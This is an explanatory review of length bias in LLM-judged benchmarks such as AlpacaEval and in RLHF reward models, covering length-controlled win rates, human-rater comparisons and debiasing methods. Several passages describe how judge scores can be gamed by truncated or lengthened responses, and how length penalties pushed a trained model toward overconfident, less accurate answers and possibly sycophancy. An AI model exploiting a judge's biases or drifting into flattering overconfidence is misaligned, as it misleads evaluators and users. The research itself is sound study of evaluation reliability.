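Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its AlpacaEval score from 50% to 64%, and telling it to be concise lowered the score to 23%. In length-controlled AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, the same instructions moved the score only between 42% and 52%, and the ranking of models agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. But in a test with 25 human raters, the adjusted scores matched people's choices less closely than the unadjusted scores did.

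### A language model in place of the raters

AlpacaEval is a benchmark from Stanford University. A model responds to a fixed set of 805 instructions, and an LLM judge compares each response with one from a baseline model. In the first version, from May 2023, GPT-4 was the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, was the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo has filled both roles since January 2024. The judge now gives a probability that the model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A run costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes, according to AlpacaEval's documentation.

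AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge, so any length preference in the scores is the model's. The scores are evidence about people's preferences only to the extent that the judge agrees with people. To measure that agreement, the developers had crowdworkers compare about 650 pairs of responses, with four labels per pair. The original GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, and a single crowdworker agreed with the others 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer response agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time.

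When two responses differed by more than 30 characters, the crowdworkers chose the longer one 64% of the time and the judge 68%. The crowdworkers' rate is higher than the 55.7% for WebGPT. Because the crowdworkers and the judge had such similar preferences, the developers at first didn't control for length. They also suspected that their way of collecting labels had exaggerated the human preference. Tatsu Lab warned in its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that it was unclear whether longer responses were any more useful.

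The similarity mattered less once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, because developers could then raise their scores by making their models write longer responses, including ones longer than any the crowdworkers had judged.

### Predicting the result at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They answered with a regression. For model m, baseline b and instruction x,

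log-odds that the judge prefers m = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( d / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The θ's are the overall strengths of the two models. In the length term, d is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the length coefficient. In the last term, γ_x is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ's are how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty. This term doesn't involve length, but it makes the other estimates more precise, since the baseline may be much better at programming than at other tasks.

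The function tanh never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of extreme differences. It gives 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so a third standard deviation adds very little.

Setting d to zero removes the length term. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the remaining predictions:

100 · average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Suppose that a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a difference in strength of −0.4, and that φ is 1. It does relatively well at writing emails and badly at programming, and its responses are longer than the baseline's on both:

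| | Email | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in strength | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Instruction term | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Length term | +0.76 (one standard deviation longer) | +0.96 (two standard deviations longer) |
| Total log-odds | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 72% | 49% |
| Predicted chance at equal length | 55% | 27% |

The adjustment lowers the model's average win rate on these two instructions from about 61% to 41%, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because it wrote more.

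The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if A scores 60% against B, then B scores 40% against A. Dividing the win rate by length, as some users had proposed, would generally break both properties.

This method estimates a separate length coefficient, φ, for each model, whereas style control uses one for all models. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the earlier scores. The estimate depends on whether a model does better on instructions where its response is longer relative to the baseline's. If nearly all of its responses are much longer or much shorter than the baseline's, the regression has few comparisons near equal length, so the adjusted score is an extrapolation.

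A developer could exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's responses and cut them to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated responses nearly always lost, and the regression attributed these losses to their shortness. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

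### Which scores and ranks changed?

Dubois and colleagues ran several models with their standard prompt, with a request to be as concise as possible, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The table gives each win rate before and after length control:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
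| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its raw score above that of Mixtral with its standard prompt. Length control reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 25% to 10% of the average score. Mixtral's score became almost constant, but the range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, because a request to be concise can make a model leave out useful content.

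On the leaderboard of March 2024, proprietary models generally rose. These are the largest moves among the 20 entries that the researchers list, which are the top 15 and the bottom five:

| Model | Mean length, in characters | Raw | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | Up 10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | Up 9 |
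| Contextual AI's KTO-Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | Down 8 |
| Snorkel AI's Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | Down 12 |

Guanaco fell furthest in the rankings although its score barely changed, presumably because weak models have nearly equal scores. The larger drops in score were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer responses, but it doesn't show intent, because ordinary preference training also lengthens responses.

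### Does length control bring the ranking closer to human votes?

Across 38 models that appeared in both rankings, length control raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and 1 means the order is the same. The improvement was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). Of two simpler corrections, dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave 0.96, and averaging separately over longer and shorter responses gave 0.95.

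AlpacaEval's closer match to Chatbot Arena after length control also suggests that Arena voters had a weaker preference for length than GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge, at least over the range of lengths on the leaderboard. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its scores still included any preference voters had for length. If voters had rewarded length as much as the judge did, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval should have made the two rankings less alike.

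Other researchers found lower correlations when they compared fewer models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.92 for the top 20 Arena models that were also on AlpacaEval. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.82 for nine models, and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.30 for ten highly rated models.

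All three papers introduce rival benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about their figures, especially the lowest. Raju and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.19 for Arena-Hard, whereas Li, Chiang and colleagues, who created that benchmark, measured 0.93. Still, a high correlation across 38 models of very different ability is weak evidence that a benchmark can correctly rank a few close competitors, where length is most likely to decide the result.

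### Human raters were closer to the unadjusted scores

The strongest criticism of length control comes from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, in which 25 human raters compared GPT-4 responses with AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Concise responses won 10.8% of these comparisons and detailed ones won 61.6%. The judge's raw win rates were 4 to 5 points higher, at 16.0% and 65.8%, but the gap between concise and detailed responses was nearly the same, at about 50 points for the judge and 51 for the raters. After length control, the judge's win rates were 35.2% and 54.1%, a gap of only 19 points.

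Hu and colleagues argue that length influences people's choices and that correcting for it after the judgments is unreliable. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares a model's response with a baseline response written by GPT-4 in the same length band. There are five bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words.

The raters also judged responses against these matched baselines. "Enhanced" in the table refers to a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical responses:

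| Responses | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
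| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 13.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% | 7.4% |

With matched baselines, the judge and the raters differ by only about a point. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that AdapAlpaca works better than length control. But they compare AdapAlpaca with raters' votes on pairs of similar length, and the length-controlled win rate with votes on pairs of different length. A method that removes the effect of length can't match votes that were influenced by length or the content that came with it.

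The votes against matched baselines are a fairer test of length control. For GPT-4's concise responses, the length-controlled win rate differs from the votes by 24 points when the baseline is the ordinary one and by 6 points when it is matched. Averaged over the nine combinations of three models and three prompts that Hu and colleagues tested, the difference falls from 13.6 points to 8.3. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because length control estimates quality at equal length, while the raters compared responses as the models had written them.

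The remaining error is largest for concise responses from the weaker models. Length control gives Llama's concise responses a win rate of 25.7%, but people preferred them only 7.2% of the time, even against short baselines. This may be because the regression has to extrapolate. Almost all of these responses are presumably shorter than the ordinary baseline's, so the regression must predict how the judge would have rated longer responses that Llama never wrote.

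The adjustment is also erratic for very long responses. When GPT-4 wrote 800 to 1,000 words, its raw win rate was 67.0% but its length-controlled rate was 36.2%, lower than the 43.8% for its responses of up to 200 words.

Matched responses can still differ widely in length, since a 20-word response and a 190-word response fall into the same band. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline response written to a word limit may also be padded or cut short. AdapAlpaca also needs a new set of baseline responses for every length band, whereas the regression can reuse existing judgments.

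Developers who want to predict which of two chatbots users will prefer should use raw scores, provided that the judge's preference for length resembles the users'. To find out whether training taught a model anything besides writing more, they need a comparison at similar length, which the adjusted scores estimate.

Hu and colleagues made such a comparison for TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. Average responses grew from about 200 words or slightly fewer to between 267 and 283:

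| Model size | Gain from DPO, ordinary baseline | Gain from DPO, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the win-rate gain remained with matched baselines. That is far more than the 2% of the reward gain that remained for PPO on WebGPT in Singhal and colleagues' study, although win rates and rewards are different measures.

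### Do other LLM judges prefer longer responses?

Most LLM judges have a stronger preference for longer responses than people do, but a few have a weaker one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing LLM judges, compares their choices with those of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than the annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less. On average, the judges favoured longer responses by 4.7 points more than the annotators did.

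When annotators called a comparison a tie but the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. These cases are close to an ideal test of length bias because people had rated the responses equally good. But the judge could have detected a real advantage that the annotators missed.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates useful length from filler. When the longer response was only a padded version of the shorter one, three judges, including a Llama model, preferred it, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter response had been cut off, every judge correctly preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. So a judge that rejects padding can still choose the longer response in most ordinary pairs, if the extra text is usually useful.

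The preference can be large in specialized tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), LLM judges ranked several models' answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places higher, and 3 places higher in six-turn conversations. The analysis compares answers to the same question and controls for which model wrote them, but not for how much medical information they contain.

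### How researchers use the measure in 2025 and 2026

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the public leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024 and has no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Its highest length-controlled score, 86.5%, belongs to NullModel, an entry designed to show that the benchmark can be gamed. Even with length controlled, scores can still be inflated in other ways.

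Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate to compare training methods on small open models. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026), which both propose variants of DPO, report it as their main AlpacaEval result. The choice of measure can change which method appears better. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), the new method has a lower raw win rate than DPO (44.8% versus 47.5%) but a higher length-controlled win rate (49.0% versus 48.2%).

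A lead of 0.8 points is too small to be convincing. The software reports a standard error for the length-controlled win rate, but *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that this reflects error in the regression fit, not sampling error. In that study it was at most 0.26 points, while the standard error of the raw win rate was as high as 1.9 points. A reader who relied on the smaller figure would mistake many chance differences for real ones.

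Many studies also change the judge or the baseline. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* uses GPT-4o as the judge, and warns that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena holds only for the default set-up. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses the old text-davinci-003 baseline. In that study, the SFT model wrote the longest responses, and its score fell the most under length control, by 4.6 points. Neither study's scores are comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

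Other benchmarks have adopted similar length adjustments. The second version of Arena-Hard includes one, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports the adjusted scores alongside the standard ones. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies AlpacaEval's regression to translations and finds that it changes win rates by only 1 or 2 points. This is unsurprising, because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be.

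Not all evaluations use the length-controlled win rate. EvalScope doesn't support it, according to its *alpaca_eval* documentation. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports raw win rates on the 805 instructions and tells the judge not to prefer a response merely because it is longer, but whether a judge follows that instruction needs to be tested.

A gain that remains after length control may still depend on the benchmark. *LSC-DPO* re-evaluated published models that were all trained from the same SFT model with different preference methods. These models had improved on the SFT model on AlpacaEval, but they all scored below it on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

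## Can the length preference be removed without doing harm?

Developers can keep responses from growing during RLHF, but nobody has shown that a correction removes only the unjustified part of the length preference. On WebGPT, balancing the training data by length eliminated the reward model's preference for long answers, along with most of its ability to predict raters' choices. Some newer reward models penalize correct answers for being long. In one 2026 experiment, a length penalty made responses shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

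### Balancing the training data

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length preference from the data before training the reward model. They sorted preference pairs by length difference into bins 10 tokens wide, then discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of difference. For example, if the chosen response was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300.

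| Dataset | Reward model accuracy, before and after | Correlation of reward with length, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

A reward model that ignores length can lose accuracy without being harmed if the test labels still contain the raters' length preference, because length then helps predict the labels. But on WebGPT, accuracy fell by 8.9 points, while always picking the longer answer beats guessing by only 5.7 points. The reward model therefore probably lost more than its preference for length. One possible reason is that balancing discards data, in this case at least 11% of the pairs.

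The correlation hardly changed on RLCD. Balancing makes longer and shorter responses win equally often, but some pairs can be easier to learn from than others. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a few easy pairs in which the longer response wins can still dominate training.

The effects on PPO were just as uneven. On Stack Exchange, PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 after ordinary PPO and 203 before PPO. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters still preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, responses shrank only from 94 to 82 tokens, and the win rate against ordinary PPO was 44%. The paper gives no PPO result for balanced WebGPT data.

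A method that doesn't target length did better on WebGPT. It adds training pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question is labeled as chosen, and a good answer to a different question is labeled as rejected. This trains the reward model to favor relevant answers. The correlation between reward and length fell to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. After PPO, answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. On RLCD, however, the same method produced longer responses than ordinary PPO, and they won only 44% of comparisons.

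Changing PPO itself was less successful. Singhal and colleagues tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward, strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling the reward and skipping long outputs. With the length penalty, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack Exchange. Wherever training worked, responses were still longer than the SFT model's, and length accounted for about as much of the reward gain as it did with standard PPO.

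### Learning length separately, then discarding it

*Loose lips sink ships* keeps all the data and trains two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. The method multiplies their outputs to predict which response the rater chose. If the small model already predicts the rater's choice from length, training pushes the main model less toward the same shortcut. The developer then discards the small model and uses the main one for PPO.

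This design doesn't force the small model to learn length. The researchers encourage it to learn simple patterns by giving it a higher learning rate and adding random noise to its input, which obscures the text's meaning but not its length.

After PPO with this method, an Alpaca-based model's responses to HH-RLHF prompts averaged 586 in length, compared with 689 after ordinary PPO and 513 before training. These figures are probably in characters, since responses were limited to 512 tokens. Human evaluators preferred the new responses to those from ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win. According to the paper, this comparison used only a limited number of samples.

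The correction was only partial, lowering the correlation between reward and length from 0.18 to 0.15 in the Alpaca experiment and from 0.39 to 0.30 with BLOOMZ, another language model. The small model, which was intended to capture the bias, may also have learned more than length. In a BLOOMZ experiment, it predicted raters' choices correctly 66.7% of the time, almost as often as the main model (67.5%). Length alone is unlikely to predict HH-RLHF labels that well, so discarding the small model could also discard useful information about quality.

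ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a reward model with two output layers, or heads, that share the same internal representation of a response. One head learns the part of the reward associated with length, and the other learns the rest, which the method treats as quality. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning, so the language model receives only the quality score.

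### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues changed its training objective. They started from the usual RLHF goal and subtracted α for every token in the response. Carrying this penalty through the derivation of DPO gives the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) + α · ( |y_w| − |y_l| ) )

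Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, |y| is length in tokens and σ is the logistic function. Without the last term, this is ordinary DPO.

The added term changes how much the model learns from each pair. Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just begun, so the first two terms are zero. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer, the last term is 0.5 and the predicted chance that it wins is 62%. The pair therefore has less influence than under ordinary DPO, where the prediction starts at 50%. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the prediction starts at 38% and the pair has more influence.

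On HH-RLHF and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, the length term kept responses much closer to the SFT model's length. GPT-4 preferred the dialogue responses slightly more often than those from ordinary DPO and the summaries slightly less often, but neither difference was statistically significant. With the length term and a lower β, responses were about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a β of 0.5, but their win rates were up to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

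The length term did not remove the model's underlying preference for length. With strong regularization, the implicit reward correlated negatively with length on the dataset's responses, but it still rose substantially with length on the trained model's own responses.

### Does the right length depend on the question?

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that corrections for length bias lose accuracy because they treat length the same way for every question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice may want one sentence. A correction that suppresses length for both questions will make the first person's answer too short.

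Their own method also separates a length score from a quality score, but keeps both. A third head reads the question and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + weight(question) × length score

They compared this with balancing and ODIN on WebGPT:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won |
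|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points here, compared with almost 9 in Singhal and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset. The size of the drop therefore depends on the model and training set-up as well as the data.

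The last two columns don't show that different questions call for different lengths. Bu and colleagues call a question "length-sensitive" when the longer answer won and "length-neutral" when the shorter one won, so the label depends on the raters' choice rather than on the question. Any method that reduces a preference for long answers will tend to make more errors in the first group and fewer in the second, even if the ideal length never varies.

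Their analysis of Reddit comments in SHP is better evidence. The correlation between length and people's ratings differed among forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The adaptive method followed these differences more closely than ODIN, which made little use of length in any of them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also supports the argument, because the weight on length in its regression varied with the topic and the length of the prompt.

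After PPO, answers averaged 261 tokens with the uncorrected reward model, 228 with the adaptive method, 206 with ODIN and 125 with balancing. With GPT-4o as the judge, the adaptive method won 37% of comparisons against the uncorrected model and lost 28%, ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and balancing won 25% and lost 45%. Among the corrected models, those with shorter answers did worse. Shortening may have removed useful content, or GPT-4o may favour longer answers. The adaptive method's win over the uncorrected model is harder to attribute to such a bias, because the adaptive method produced shorter answers.

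In four further tests on other datasets and language models, the adaptive reward model was more accurate than the uncorrected one only on Anthropic's data. Balancing and ODIN were less accurate than the uncorrected model in all four.

### Reward models that penalize correct answers for being long

In March 2026, Fein and colleagues reported signs of overcorrection in the mathematics test described earlier, which pairs an incorrect answer with either a concise or a wordy correct one. The oldest of the five reward models they tested, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, was no better than chance at picking the concise correct answer over the incorrect one. It usually picked the correct answer when that answer was wordy, so it seems to have responded to length rather than correctness.

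Several leading newer models showed the opposite pattern, picking the correct answer less often when it was wordy and in some cases preferring a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to eliminate a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this introduced the reverse bias. A wrong answer shouldn't be preferred to a correct one for being shorter, even if readers might reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school mathematics problem. But part of the penalty would be justified if the language model that lengthened the solutions also introduced errors.

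The researchers corrected both kinds of bias by editing the reward model's internal representation. They averaged the representations of wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from the representation h of each new response:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers in both the DeBERTa model and the newer ones, without reducing accuracy on the concise answers.

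Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show how large an overcorrection can be. They tested three corrections to a reward model called FsfairX on RM-Bench, where the correct answer is the more elaborate one in the easy subset and the plainer one in the hard subset:

| Correction | Easy subset | Hard subset | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
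| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Subtract 0.001 per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtract the average reward at each length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Edit neurons associated with style | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the average reward at each length reversed the bias but left overall accuracy unchanged, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the reversal. The reward model now did about 20 points better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

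The last row shows results for Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which replaces the activity of selected neurons with typical values. They report that it avoids the trade-off between the two subsets, but with FsfairX it changed the results very little. With a second reward model, it raised accuracy on the hard subset by about 2 points.

The researchers also used corrected reward models to label data for DPO. They tested the penalty and the length-average correction with two reward models and two language models. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose in all eight cases, and the raw win rate fell in seven. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the longer responses were more useful or just appealed to the judge.

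### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A correction can also shift the problem from length to something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and in May 2026 they reported an experiment in which it occurred. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, using GRPO and a recent reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and reduced the reward in proportion to length:

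adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, for a total of 12 runs. At a λ of 8, every 100 tokens cost 8 points of reward. The runs with λ at 0 had no length penalty, so they show what RLHF did by itself. Results changed as follows as the penalty increased:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
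| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | – | Unchanged |

An AUROC of 0.5 means that the model's stated confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. TriviaQA asks for free-text answers to factual questions, while MMLU is a multiple-choice test on many subjects. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

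The model trained with the penalty became more confident but gave fewer correct answers on TriviaQA. Without the penalty, both measures stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty, rather than RLHF in general, caused the change.

Hedging probably explains part of the result. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" add words, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models also tend to give them lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that five reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. Leaving out the hedge therefore shortens the response and can also raise its score. Hedging doesn't explain why factual accuracy fell. Shorter responses may leave the model less room to work towards an answer, which would matter less on a multiple-choice test.

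A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

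The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of harm but not how often it does. Two of its researchers also led the study of the mathematics test, so the two papers are not fully independent.

### Why tests on fixed response pairs miss the problem

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of response pairs. They measure how often it picks the better response and whether its scores still correlate with length. But RLHF trains on responses that the language model generates, and these can combine length with other features differently from the responses in the test set.

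Confidence gives a simple illustration. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's responses, with standard deviations of 50 tokens and 0.1, and that the reward is a linear function of both. Under the formula for the best possible model, a length penalty changes average confidence by

−(penalty per token) × (correlation of length with confidence) × 50 × 0.1 / β

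If the starting model's longer responses contain more hedging, length and confidence are negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.5, a length penalty of 0.002 per token and a β of 0.05, average confidence rises by 0.1. If length and confidence are uncorrelated, the same penalty leaves average confidence unchanged. A fixed set of responses from other models isn't enough to determine which case applies.

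Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test set, and differ only in the language model that RLHF starts from. Any score computed on the test set is the same in all four cases. Yet after training, the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias to a different feature in a third, and makes responses worse without such a shift in the fourth. Knowing the true quality of every response in the test set would not help predict these outcomes, because the difference appears only in the responses written after training.

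They also found the problem in a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that trend, much like the length-average method in Shinoda and colleagues' table. On AlpacaEval responses pooled across prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 for five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer ones.

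The researchers then used the corrected reward models to select the best of several responses to each prompt. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points with one of the reward models.

Finally, Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish that the method had removed a bias without creating or worsening another:

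- Five had at least one setting in which the measure of true quality fell. For two of these, the evidence came from the reviewers' own tests.
- Twelve reported better quality in the responses produced after training or selection, but didn't track enough other biases.
- The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in quality after training or selection at all.

None of the 30 studies measured how confident the resulting model was, and most lack the measurements needed to tell whether their methods failed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train, or select responses from, at least two different language models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. These checks would rule out only the side effects that were measured.

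### A correction tested on Arena votes

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published BIASREDUCER, a method that corrects several biases at once. It edits only the reward model's final layer, which turns the internal representation into a score. The method first learns which patterns in the representation correspond to features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature, it finds the edit that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. Given a new dataset, it estimates which features affect the scores most and applies up to four edits, without using the dataset's preference labels.

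One of its tests uses the Arena votes described earlier, in which people rejected the longer response. The edits raised the average agreement of five reward models with the voters from 32.8% to 50.8%. After editing, agreement for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 69.6%. A method that retrained the reward models reached an average of 37.6%.

An average of 50.8% is no better than guessing. It is also hard to interpret, because the shorter response won every vote in the test, so a rule that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. The test can show that a reward model favours long responses less than before, but not whether it now favours short ones too much. Checking that would require a matching set of votes in which the longer response won.

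Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with one of the edited reward models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10:

| Language model | Reward model | Mean length, in words | Quality | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 4.53 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 4.01 | 0.03 |

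Responses became shorter and less sycophantic, with no clear loss of quality. This is stronger evidence than a test on fixed pairs, because it comes from responses the models wrote after training. But the main results for these runs don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, both of which got worse under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.
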